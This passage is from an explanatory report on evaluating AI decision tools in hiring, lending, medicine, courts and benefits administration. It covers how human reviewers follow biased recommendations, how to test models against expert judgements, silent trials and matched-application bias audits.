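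The edits are a bigger source of doubt, because a language model that makes a loan application sound more formal may also make the applicant sound better organised. The automatic check catches only some of these accidental changes. Some edited files are also odd, such as one that gave a man with a Hispanic name a Hindu affiliation. The model that reads the stated reasons makes mistakes too. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 sampled cases, and it more often reported a citation they didn't see than missed one they did, so its errors probably hide some unstated biases.

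The effects are small, and only 67% have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. This is hard to reconcile with the strict significance threshold, unless the researchers calculated the intervals without using the pairing. An earlier manual search on the same résumés found larger shifts of 6 to 12 points. Arcuschin and colleagues think their effects are smaller partly because the models wrote out their reasoning, which seems to reduce bias even when it doesn't reveal it.

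Some of the features may also be legitimate. A lender could have a reason to consider whether an applicant understood an English contract, though it should then state this in its criteria. Spanish is harder to defend as a factor, because the job description did not ask for it. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to the ability to speak another language. The search can list influences for an institution to examine, but someone still has to decide which ones are acceptable.

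### Reviewers and biased recommendations

In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, 2025). *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well human review protects applicants from biased AI recommendations.

The researchers recruited 528 people online to screen candidates for 16 jobs, half paying about $30,000–35,000 a year and half about $110,000–135,000. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four had equally good résumés, and of these, two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any round in which the participant chose him. This and other exclusions left 1,526 rounds.

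Each participant first chose without any recommendation. In later rounds they saw a neutral recommendation, a moderately biased one and a severely biased one. The recommendations were simulated, but the moderate bias matched the average bias of three real models that rank résumés. The severely biased recommendations included candidates of only one race. Some participants saw biases that fit common stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse.

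The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose two White candidates and one other, instead of the opposite.

| Recommendation | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favours White candidates about 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favours White candidates about 25% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
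| Recommends no White candidates | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, people's choices closely matched the recommendations, with no statistically significant difference. With severe bias, they resisted the recommendations a little. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were much less likely to choose mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs when the model recommended no White candidates. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a detectable difference.

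This is strong evidence that human reviewers can carry a model's bias into their decisions, but weaker evidence that they accept bad decisions. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so following the model didn't mean choosing a worse one, and a single list of two White men doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Real candidates usually differ, and a recruiter might resist a recommendation to reject the better one. But small biases do most of their damage in close calls, and a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time would also have trouble noticing a pattern.

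Before screening, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Choices that went against the stereotype rose by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The increase appeared across the different recommendations, so the test may have changed how people matched races to jobs without making them less likely to follow the model.

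Professionals don't always follow a model so closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with fair or biased AI recommendations. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that these reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later account (2025) adds that they were as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice, so they weren't identifying and rejecting the biased recommendations. Ignoring most advice limits the harm from a biased model but leaves the reviewers' own biases in place.

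*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters searching by themselves produced fairer lists by gender than the AI did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's candidates first and then searched for more. These recruiters added to the AI's list, whereas a reviewer who can only approve or reject a recommendation never sees the people the model left out.

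### Medicine: more right answers and some new errors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, with links to medical sources. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

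The sources helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. Physicians who had started with the wrong answer accepted a correct one from the model 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they didn't. When the physicians were right and the model was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model's answer, and in 2 of 25 if none did.

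These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been more willing to see support for it in the source. Either way, a citation is poor evidence that the reviewer has caught the error.

Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult GPT-4o on six fictional cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct advice. Professional experience helps more, but even very experienced reviewers can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced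 readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the later ones.

Copying may be less common in real clinics than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the model's text. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about whether physicians would catch the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot was usually right, the notes would look similar whether or not physicians had checked its assessment.

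### Courts: checking a quotation

The most encouraging result comes from a court. When a debt collector sues and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment only if the collector's papers meet certain legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built with GPT-4.1 that checks seven requirements and links each answer to an exact quotation or table in the case file.

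After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 real cases from Los Angeles, half of the students with the tool and half without. The tool raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time for each requirement by about a quarter. Accuracy on whether the claim met the legal deadline rose from 78% to 88%. Students followed some of the tool's wrong answers but caught most of them, and on most requirements they were slightly more accurate than the tool alone.

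Citations probably worked better here because the students could check them. Anyone can open page 2 of a complaint and see whether it gives the date of the last payment, but deciding whether a medical article supports a diagnosis takes much of the expertise the physician wanted help with. The students gained most when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. Both groups missed half of the cases in which the collector hadn't proved it owned the debt, which takes more reasoning to judge, though there were only six such cases.

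The students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average four, so the results may not carry over directly to the court.

### Benefits advice: trusting good and bad advice alike

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food assistance. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw prepared suggestions, and the researchers varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%. With nearly perfect suggestions, caseworkers got 76% right.

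On individual questions, a wrong suggestion lowered caseworkers' accuracy from 38% to about 20%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, although caseworkers would usually have answered these correctly without help.

The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot still got only 65% right. Both problems seem to arise because the caseworkers couldn't tell how good their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and this share didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality. A general warning to trust the model less might therefore reduce the harm from bad suggestions but make people reject even more good ones.

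Staff approval is also a poor test of whether a tool works. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that helped Colorado officials write follow-up questions about unemployment claims. The officials rated it highly, and their questions were better than those in past cases. But a control group working without the model did just as well.

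### Recording a human judgement first

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a common design for experiments on AI advice, in which a person makes a decision, sees the model's advice and decides again. An institution could use the same steps in its reviews to measure how often reviewers correct a mistake after seeing the model's answer, and how often they abandon a correct judgement.

Recording a judgement first makes over-reliance visible but doesn't necessarily prevent it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had already recorded their answers, and still gave up 15 of those 23 correct ones. None of these experiments compares people who recorded a judgement first with people who did not, so we don't know how much doing so protects against over-reliance, if at all. Reviewers must also read each file in full without help, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed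 to save. Doing this for a random sample of files would take less time and would still show how much the model changes reviewers' minds.

### Requiring reasons for agreement

Many review systems make it easier to approve a recommendation than to overrule it. A reviewer can approve with one click but has to write an explanation to overrule. In the Veterans Affairs cuts, for example, the employee who wanted to keep a contract had to justify it. Requiring a reason for either decision would at least equalise the effort.

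The evidence for this is indirect. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Guided reflection demands more than filling in a box, where a busy reviewer can paste the model's explanation. It would be better to ask the reviewer for the strongest fact in the file against the recommendation, because they can't answer that by copying an argument in its favour.

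Warnings on particular cases have more direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, reliability ratings from three other models, shown as a score and a coloured light. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

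The trial tested the warnings together, so it doesn't show which one helped. This kind of light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all the models favor younger applicants, the light may stay green, and the reviewer will have even less reason to check.

### Sampling approved cases

Errors in approved cases can go unnoticed for years because nobody has a reason to reopen them. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. People made these decisions without the tool, and most of the defendants had never appeared in court to object.

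If 4% of approvals have a serious defect, a random sample of 75 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.96⁷⁵), though estimating the rate precisely takes a much larger sample. The second reader should not see the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, since either could lead to the same mistake. Federal and state teams already do something similar for unemployment offices, reviewing a random selection of decisions every quarter.

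The sample should also include refusals. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of refusals of food assistance in the US are incorrect, and many people wrongly refused may never appeal.

Sampling works best for errors a reader can spot in a single file, such as a missed deadline or a wrong amount. It is much less useful for a bias like Claude's preference for applicants from minority religions, because each affected decision can look like a reasonable judgement about debt. Finding such a bias requires a matched-application test.

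## Testing a model against expert decisions

Sampling approved cases finds errors only after they have affected someone. An institution can find many of them earlier by running the model on past cases and comparing its verdicts with those of experts. It would first define the decision and the harm each kind of error does. It would then collect past cases with fresh expert judgements, add rare and altered cases, run the model on all of them several times, and study its errors. If the results are good enough, the institution would hold a silent trial, running the model on real incoming cases without letting its output affect any decision.

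### Defining the decision

The model has to be given a question that experts can also answer. Two people can compare their answers to "Does this protocol need review by the full board?", but "Assess this protocol" is too vague to test. The answer also has to be what the institution needs to know. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes interviews with child-welfare workers, whose use of an algorithm's advice depended partly on whether they saw a mismatch between what it predicted and what their decisions were meant to achieve. A funder could have the same problem if its grants are meant for people who couldn't do the work without them, but the model accurately predicts which applicants will publish the most.

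The institution should then write down how much harm each kind of error does. A wrongly flagged research protocol takes up perhaps an hour of a reviewer's time, while a missed serious problem may lead to participants being injured. A board that considers one miss as bad as 50 wrong flags should accept 30 more wrong flags to prevent one miss. The institution should also set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose marks that the model has already reached.

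### Collecting the cases

Most of the test cases should be a random sample of recent files, kept as they arrived, even if pages are missing. At least two experts should judge each file without seeing the model's verdict, each other's judgement or the original decision.

If 5% of protocols have a serious problem, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten. The institution can add more from its archive, such as studies it later stopped for safety reasons. It can also change the deciding fact in ordinary files, for example by adding a valid excuse to a late benefit claim. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes near-copies of borderline requests, some with facts that call for approval under the rules and others with facts that call for denial. Pairs like these would make good test cases because a model can't get both right by relying on what is typical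 of such requests.

### When experts disagree

Some disagreements between a model and experts arise because the record is imprecise. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) describes a medical note that placed an injury "about a decade ago". The human annotators recorded an approximate date and the program did not. This counted as the program's error, although the note gave no exact date.

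After judging the files separately, the experts should meet and explain their differences. If an expert overlooked a fact, that expert can correct the answer. If the experts read a criterion differently, someone with authority over the criterion should clarify it, and the experts should judge the affected files again.

Experts will sometimes still disagree after agreeing on the facts and the meaning of the rule. Scoring a model against the majority vote would then penalise it for siding with a competent minority. It is better to leave these cases out of the accuracy figure, report how many there are, and check whether the model refers them to a person.

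Knowing how often experts agree with each other also helps in interpreting a model's result. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, seven models assigned urgency levels to 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physician's level 61.7% of the time. This low rate is hard to interpret because two physicians might also disagree about many of these patients, and with only one recorded level per patient, we can't tell how often they would.

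### When past decisions were biased

A past decision shows what the institution did, which may have been wrong. If an admissions office used to undervalue applicants from rural schools, a model that copies this bias will agree with the old decisions more often than a fairer model would. The office can still use the old files, but experts should reassess them with names and other irrelevant details hidden. Agreement with the original decisions is worth calculating separately because it shows how much the model would change current practice.

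New judgements can't correct evidence that was biased when it entered the file, such as an unfair reference from a supervisor. Real outcomes have a different problem, because some are never observed. A bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. If it used to refuse most self-employed applicants, its repayment records will include only the few it trusted most. The bank could have experts judge a sample of the refusals, or lend to a small random share of borderline applicants and see whether they repay.

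Bias from past decisions can also enter through the prompt if the institution gives the model those decisions as examples. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* proposes reversing the recorded outcomes of the examples and measuring how much the model's decisions change. If they change a lot, the model is likely to copy old mistakes as well as sound precedents.

### What 93% agreement can hide

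Suppose a board tests a model on 1,000 protocols, and its experts find a serious problem in 50 of them.

| | Model flags it | Model clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No serious problem | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The model matches the experts' decisions on 930 protocols, or 93%. A program that automatically cleared every protocol would match them on 95%. The model misses 20 of the 50 serious problems, or 40%, and only 30 of its 80 flags are correct.

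Cohen's kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement that chance would produce. The experts find a problem in 5% of protocols and the model flags 8%. If the two were unrelated, both would flag 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of protocols and both would clear 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%, so they would agree on 87.8% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the model achieves:

κ = (0.93 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.052 / 0.122 ≈ 0.43

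A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The program that clears everything would score 0.

Kappa treats missed problems and wrong flags alike, so a model that missed 50 of 80 serious problems and wrongly flagged 20 protocols would also score 0.43. Kappa also depends on how common serious problems are. If the board filled half of its test set with serious cases, the original model would score about 0.55 with the same error rates, while its raw agreement would fall to 77%. About 92% of its flags would be right, compared with 37.5% in the realistic mix. A board that adds serious cases to its test should therefore report the miss rate and the wrong-flag rate separately, then use them to calculate how the model would perform on the board's normal mix of protocols.

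A model can have a high agreement rate and still make serious errors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. A reader could not tell from that figure that the model made an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of cases, or that in another 8.0% the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was absent from the final version.

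### How many serious cases a test needs

With only 50 serious cases, the 40% miss rate is itself uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%.

Even a perfect result can be weak evidence. Suppose the model finds the problem in all 60 serious cases it receives. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The result is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate after *n* cases without a miss is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

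To bring the limit down to 1%, the board would need to test the model on 300 serious cases without a miss. If only 5% of protocols are serious, that would take about 6,000 protocols, so smaller boards would have to pool their archives. The cases must also be independent. Ten altered versions of each of six protocols don't count as 60 cases, because a model that judges one version correctly will probably judge the others correctly too.

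### Repeated runs and the study of errors

The institution should run every case several times with the prompt and settings it plans to use. A few runs will reveal many unstable verdicts but won't accurately measure how unstable they are. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* selected 65 requests that a DeepSeek model had approved in one, two or three of four runs. In 34 further runs of each request, only 24 of the 65 had an approval rate between 25% and 75%. Many of the others had probably looked borderline by chance, because even a request that a model approves 95% of the time has a 19% chance of at least one refusal in four runs. A reasonable compromise is to run every case about five times, then run those with mixed verdicts another 30 times.

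Someone who knows the work should then read every missed problem and a sample of the wrong flags to find out what caused each error. Once staff have changed the prompt to fix particular errors, they need to test it on new cases, because good results on the old ones may only show that the new prompt works on those cases.

Evaluators should also compare the model's errors with those of the human reviewers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10 of the 50 serious problems and the model misses 20. If their errors are unrelated, about four problems will get past both. If the model misses all 10 that the reviewer misses, it adds no protection, even though its miss rate hasn't changed.

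### Weighting fairness by harm

Some tests weight their scores by the severity of harm. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combines 12 datasets from nine areas of use into one fairness score for each of eight models. Medicine, law, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3; education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2; and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1.

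Most of the tests measure how much a model's answers change with details such as gender, ethnicity or age. In the hiring test, Mekky and colleagues matched 500 résumés with job advertisements and added phrases such as "Arab female" to the résumés. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict in 9.1% of cases and the smallest Llama model in 37.0%. They report no repeat runs of the unchanged résumés, so some of these changes may be noise.

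They then converted each model's result on a dataset into a score *s* between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^z)

Here *z* is how far the model's bias lies above the average of the eight models, in standard deviations. A model with average bias gets 0.5. The HALF score is the weighted average of these scores, multiplied by 100. The table's last column gives the unweighted average of the same 12 published scores.

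| Model | HALF score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| o4-mini | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.3 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 | 42.7 |

Weighting by harm appears to change the ranking of the eight models only slightly. Mekky and colleagues conclude that it changes the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place, but this appears to be a mistake, because the "unweighted" score they print for each model comes from just one dataset, a chatbot test called BBQ. Compared with a ranking based on a true average, the weighted ranking only swaps o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and the bottom two models with each other, and the gaps between the swapped models are small.

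The study gives better support for its other main finding, that a model can do well in one area and badly in another. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.81 on medical exam questions but 0.28 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

The scores are relative to the other models, so they are hard to use as a pass mark. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one mental-health dataset, where demographic details changed its accuracy measure by a little over 2 percentage points on average. Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same, 0.12, on another, but the average change there was 14.6 points, largely because it refused to answer many of the prompts. A model can also get a good fairness score by doing almost equally badly for every group. The three Llama models had the best fairness scores on the human-rights cases, but their accuracy measure was only about 12% to 26%.

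HALF doesn't test how a model would perform on an institution's own files, or whether biased answers would lead to the harms its weights are based on. It also gives every error within an area the same weight, so it can't show whether a model wrongly rejects good applicants or wrongly accepts bad ones. An institution that wants to automate one decision would learn more by weighting the errors in its own test.

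### Revising the model and the criteria in rounds

The first test of a model rarely leads directly to a decision to use it. In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) propose testing in rounds and recording each round on a card, even if it ends without a release. The card lists the model, prompt, scoring criteria, weights, results and decision. Experts use the scores from each round to revise the criteria and prompt for the next.

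They applied this to Redo.io, a nonprofit that prepares statistical reports for people challenging convictions or sentences under California's Racial Justice Act. Ordinary software calculates the racial disparities, and a language model writes an explanation, which a lawyer must review before filing. There are nine criteria, including whether the report explains the uncertainty in a figure and the limits of the data.

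In the second round, the researchers compared 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 18 reports. Another language model scored every report 15 times. The researchers gave the comparison of statistical methods five times the weight of the other criteria because, they write, it had been the weakest in the first round. But their published figures imply that three criteria about sample size had scored lower, at about 0.5, while the comparison of statistical methods had scored 0.69. Cost and speed also counted. Claude Opus (the paper gives no version numbers) with high reasoning won with 11.94 points out of 14.

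The winner then wrote 30 reports, which the scoring model and three experts assessed. The scoring model's average score was 0.92 out of 1, up 0.21 from the first round, and the experts' average was 0.88, up 0.10. But for comparing statistical methods, the scoring model's score rose only from 0.69 to 0.74, and the experts' score fell slightly to 0.76. For explaining the limits of the data, the experts gave 0.96 and the scoring model gave 0.75.

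Komarla and Szymanski decided to revise the system again before releasing it. They recommend a minimum score for each criterion, because a system can have a good average and still fail one of them. They had set no minimums in advance, but note that the system would have failed two criteria if the minimum had been 0.80.

The experts' agreement was only 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Komarla and Szymanski took this to mean that the criteria were ambiguous, and they plan to train the experts to apply them consistently. Alpha may have been low partly because most scores were high, since it can be low when scores vary little. But the experts' scores for comparing statistical methods differed widely, so they did disagree about that.

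The choice of model is also less certain than the scores suggest, because the text and the results table differ on which model did the scoring. According to the text, a single GPT model scored every candidate, including three from its own family. The table lists Claude Opus as the scorer for those three. If the table is right, the two families had different scorers, and their scores aren't directly comparable.

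The study doesn't show which change produced the improvement, because the researchers revised several parts of the system at once. They also didn't test whether lawyers notice the remaining errors or whether the reports help anyone in court.

### A silent trial in two emergency departments

Tests on past cases can miss problems that appear only when files arrive incomplete and in real time. A silent trial can find these problems before they affect anyone. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a silent trial of a medical AI system that was not a language model. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the system's accuracy fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the first silent trial. After the developers fixed the faults, it scored 0.85 and 0.91 in two further trials.

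*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial at two University of California San Diego hospitals of a system that uses a language model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospitals already had a tool called COMPOSER, which calculates an hourly risk score between 0 and 1 from vital signs, laboratory results and other data. COMPOSER could not read doctors' notes, and most of its alarms were false.

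The new system still raises an alarm whenever the COMPOSER score is above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, it uses Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that runs inside the hospital's secure computing system. For each of about 50 signs and symptoms, the system retrieves the five most relevant passages from the patient's notes, prompts Mixtral three times to check whether the sign is present, and takes the majority answer. A separate formula then ranks sepsis against 18 other conditions with similar symptoms. The system raises an alarm if sepsis is among the top five and Mixtral has detected a suspected bacterial infection.

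The researchers adjusted the system on patients from September 2023 and tested it on patients from October to December. The silent trial covered 754 emergency visits between 1 May and 15 June 2024, and 139 of the patients developed sepsis. The system ran every hour on live records, including unfinished notes, but the nurses never saw its alarms.

| | Sepsis cases detected | Alarms that were correct | False alarms in a 20-bed unit |
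|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, past cases | 72.9% | 22.6% | One every 1.4 hours |
| With Mixtral, past cases | 72.1% | 52.9% | One every 5.7 hours |
| COMPOSER alone, silent trial | 70.8% | 25.1% | One every 1.5 hours |
| With Mixtral, silent trial | 70.8% | 58.2% | One every 5.8 hours |

The results were nearly the same for past and live cases, which is good evidence that unfinished notes did not seriously impair the system. Adding Mixtral removed about three-quarters of the false alarms. But the system still missed about 41 of the 139 sepsis cases, and because the trial was small, the true detection rate could be between roughly 63% and 78%.

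Two choices in the scoring probably make the system look more accurate than it is. The study included only patients whose COMPOSER score went above 0.5 at least once, so a sepsis patient whose score stayed lower doesn't count as a miss. It also counted an alarm as correct for a patient with sepsis if sepsis was anywhere in the top five conditions, but as false for a patient without sepsis only if sepsis ranked first. Nurses might therefore see more false alarms than the table shows.

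Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. These alarms might have been useful, though the physicians were judging their own system and knew it had raised an alarm. The definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered a blood culture and antibiotics, so if doctors overlooked an infection, a correct alarm would have counted as false.

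The hospitals later used the version with a language model. The conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) also reports that this version did not delay antibiotics.

### Planning a silent trial

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review which found that silent trials vary widely and lack clear guidelines. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* describes its study of 493 hospital admissions as "shadow-mode", another term for a silent trial, but the study used past records. Because the name can be misleading, an institution buying a system should ask whether the trial ran on live cases.

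A silent trial has to last long enough for serious cases to arise and their outcomes to be known. A board that receives 20 protocols a week, 5% of them serious, would need more than a year to receive 60 serious ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial of a homelessness prediction system (again not a language model) in which researchers listed 100 people at risk in September 2022 and waited a year. Twenty-two of them used homelessness services, and 17 of the 100 would have received help that the existing process did not give them.

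The institution should also decide in advance what to do if the hidden output points to an immediate danger. Someone outside the decision could check the most serious flags each day and record every time they step in.

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the model. At Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, staff watched clinicians use a language model and found that slow computer systems delayed its advice. Testing before deployment had missed this, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). A good model may also make little difference to outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the difference was not significant after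 adjustment.

### Why a public benchmark is not enough

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with fixed answers. A high score is a reason to include a model in a local test, but *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) notes that benchmark scores often correlate poorly with how well an application works in practice. The questions rarely resemble an institution's files, and a model may have seen the published answers in training.

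The answers a model is tested against may also be wrong. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians worked out their own answers to 50 questions from a benchmark of medical calculations. The researchers had recomputed the benchmark's answers, and these matched the physicians' answers much better than the original ones did.

A benchmark also tests a model without the institution's prompt, documents and software, which can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Shashikumar and colleagues detected 34.4% of sepsis cases when they asked Mixtral directly whether a patient's notes showed sepsis, and 72.1% when they asked it about individual symptoms and combined the answers.

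### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version and setup tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new models and institutions change their prompts and documents. Any of these changes can alter verdicts, and a new model may also need a different cutoff score.

The institution should keep a private set of test cases, run the old and new models on it several times, and compare individual verdicts as well as totals. Suppose each model misses 20 of 50 serious problems, but the old model caught ten of those the new one misses. The miss rate is unchanged, but reviewers who had learned to rely on the old model to catch those ten problems would now overlook them.

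An institution that changes models should also run another silent trial, even if it is shorter than the first. The San Diego team tested a smaller model instead of assuming it would do the same job. Shashikumar and Nemati's *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* compares Llama-3 8B with Mixtral in the same system. An institution that lacks the resources to repeat its tests should ask the provider to keep the old version available, and find out when it will be withdrawn. It should still rerun some test cases regularly, because the applications it receives will change even if the model does not.

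## Auditing for unequal treatment

Comparing a model with experts shows how often it is wrong, but not whether it would have treated the same applicant differently under another name. Testing that requires matched applications, which differ only in a signal of the applicant's group, such as a name. The result can depend heavily on the test's design, and audits of GPT-3.5 alone have produced conflicting results on whether it favours women or men. An auditor has to decide what the signal will be, whether the model will judge files one at a time or side by side, and whether it will be obvious that only the signal differs. The number and variety of files determine how small a difference the audit can detect.

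### Rating, ranking and dividing money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether such choices explain the disagreements. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million real campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe as a guide. Each appeal was attributed to a man and a woman from each of four racial groups, making 600 requests in which only the names signalled race and sex. Each of the eight combinations had five names, and people in an earlier survey had rated all 40 names as sounding about equally competent and hardworking.

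Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked requests in small groups, and divided $10,000 within the same groups. In the transparent version of a racial comparison, the requests were identical except for the name. In the disguised version, each person had a different story, and Lukk rotated the stories so that each appeared equally often with every race.

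When the models rated requests one at a time, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked requests, Asian applicants placed 0.067 places lower than White applicants, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic applicants placed 0.044 places lower, just short of statistical significance, and Black applicants did about as well as White applicants. All the effects were very small, and switching from rating to ranking clearly reversed the result only for Asian applicants.

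Presentation had a bigger effect on how the models divided money. When the requests differed only in the name, the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting it equally in only about a third of racial comparisons. When the stories differed too, the typical model split the money equally in just 2% of racial comparisons and 28% of gender comparisons. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102.

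Some of that increase may be due to chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so a model that gave White applicants $100 more and one that gave them $100 less both counted as $100. Random differences therefore add to the average instead of cancelling out. This can happen when every story gets a different amount, but not when a model splits the money equally. Comparing names from the same group would show how much of the $121 is noise.

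The stated cause of a person's need mattered far more than race or gender. In one rent appeal, the applicant could no longer get to work because, depending on the version, their car had been damaged in an accident, had broken down after they put off repairs, or had been damaged in an accident involving a drink-driving offence. Across all the appeals, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had made a poor choice, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Saying that the person had started treatment, or taken a similar step, added $795.

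Whether this is unfair depends on the institution. A charity may want to reward people who seek treatment, while a hardship fund may have a rule against considering blame. The prompt didn't mention blame. When Lukk told the models to favour whoever would benefit most, the typical gap between cases with outside causes and cases involving poor choices grew from $165 to $280 in one set of tests. A fund that wants its model to disregard blame would probably need to tell it to, then test whether it does.

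### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

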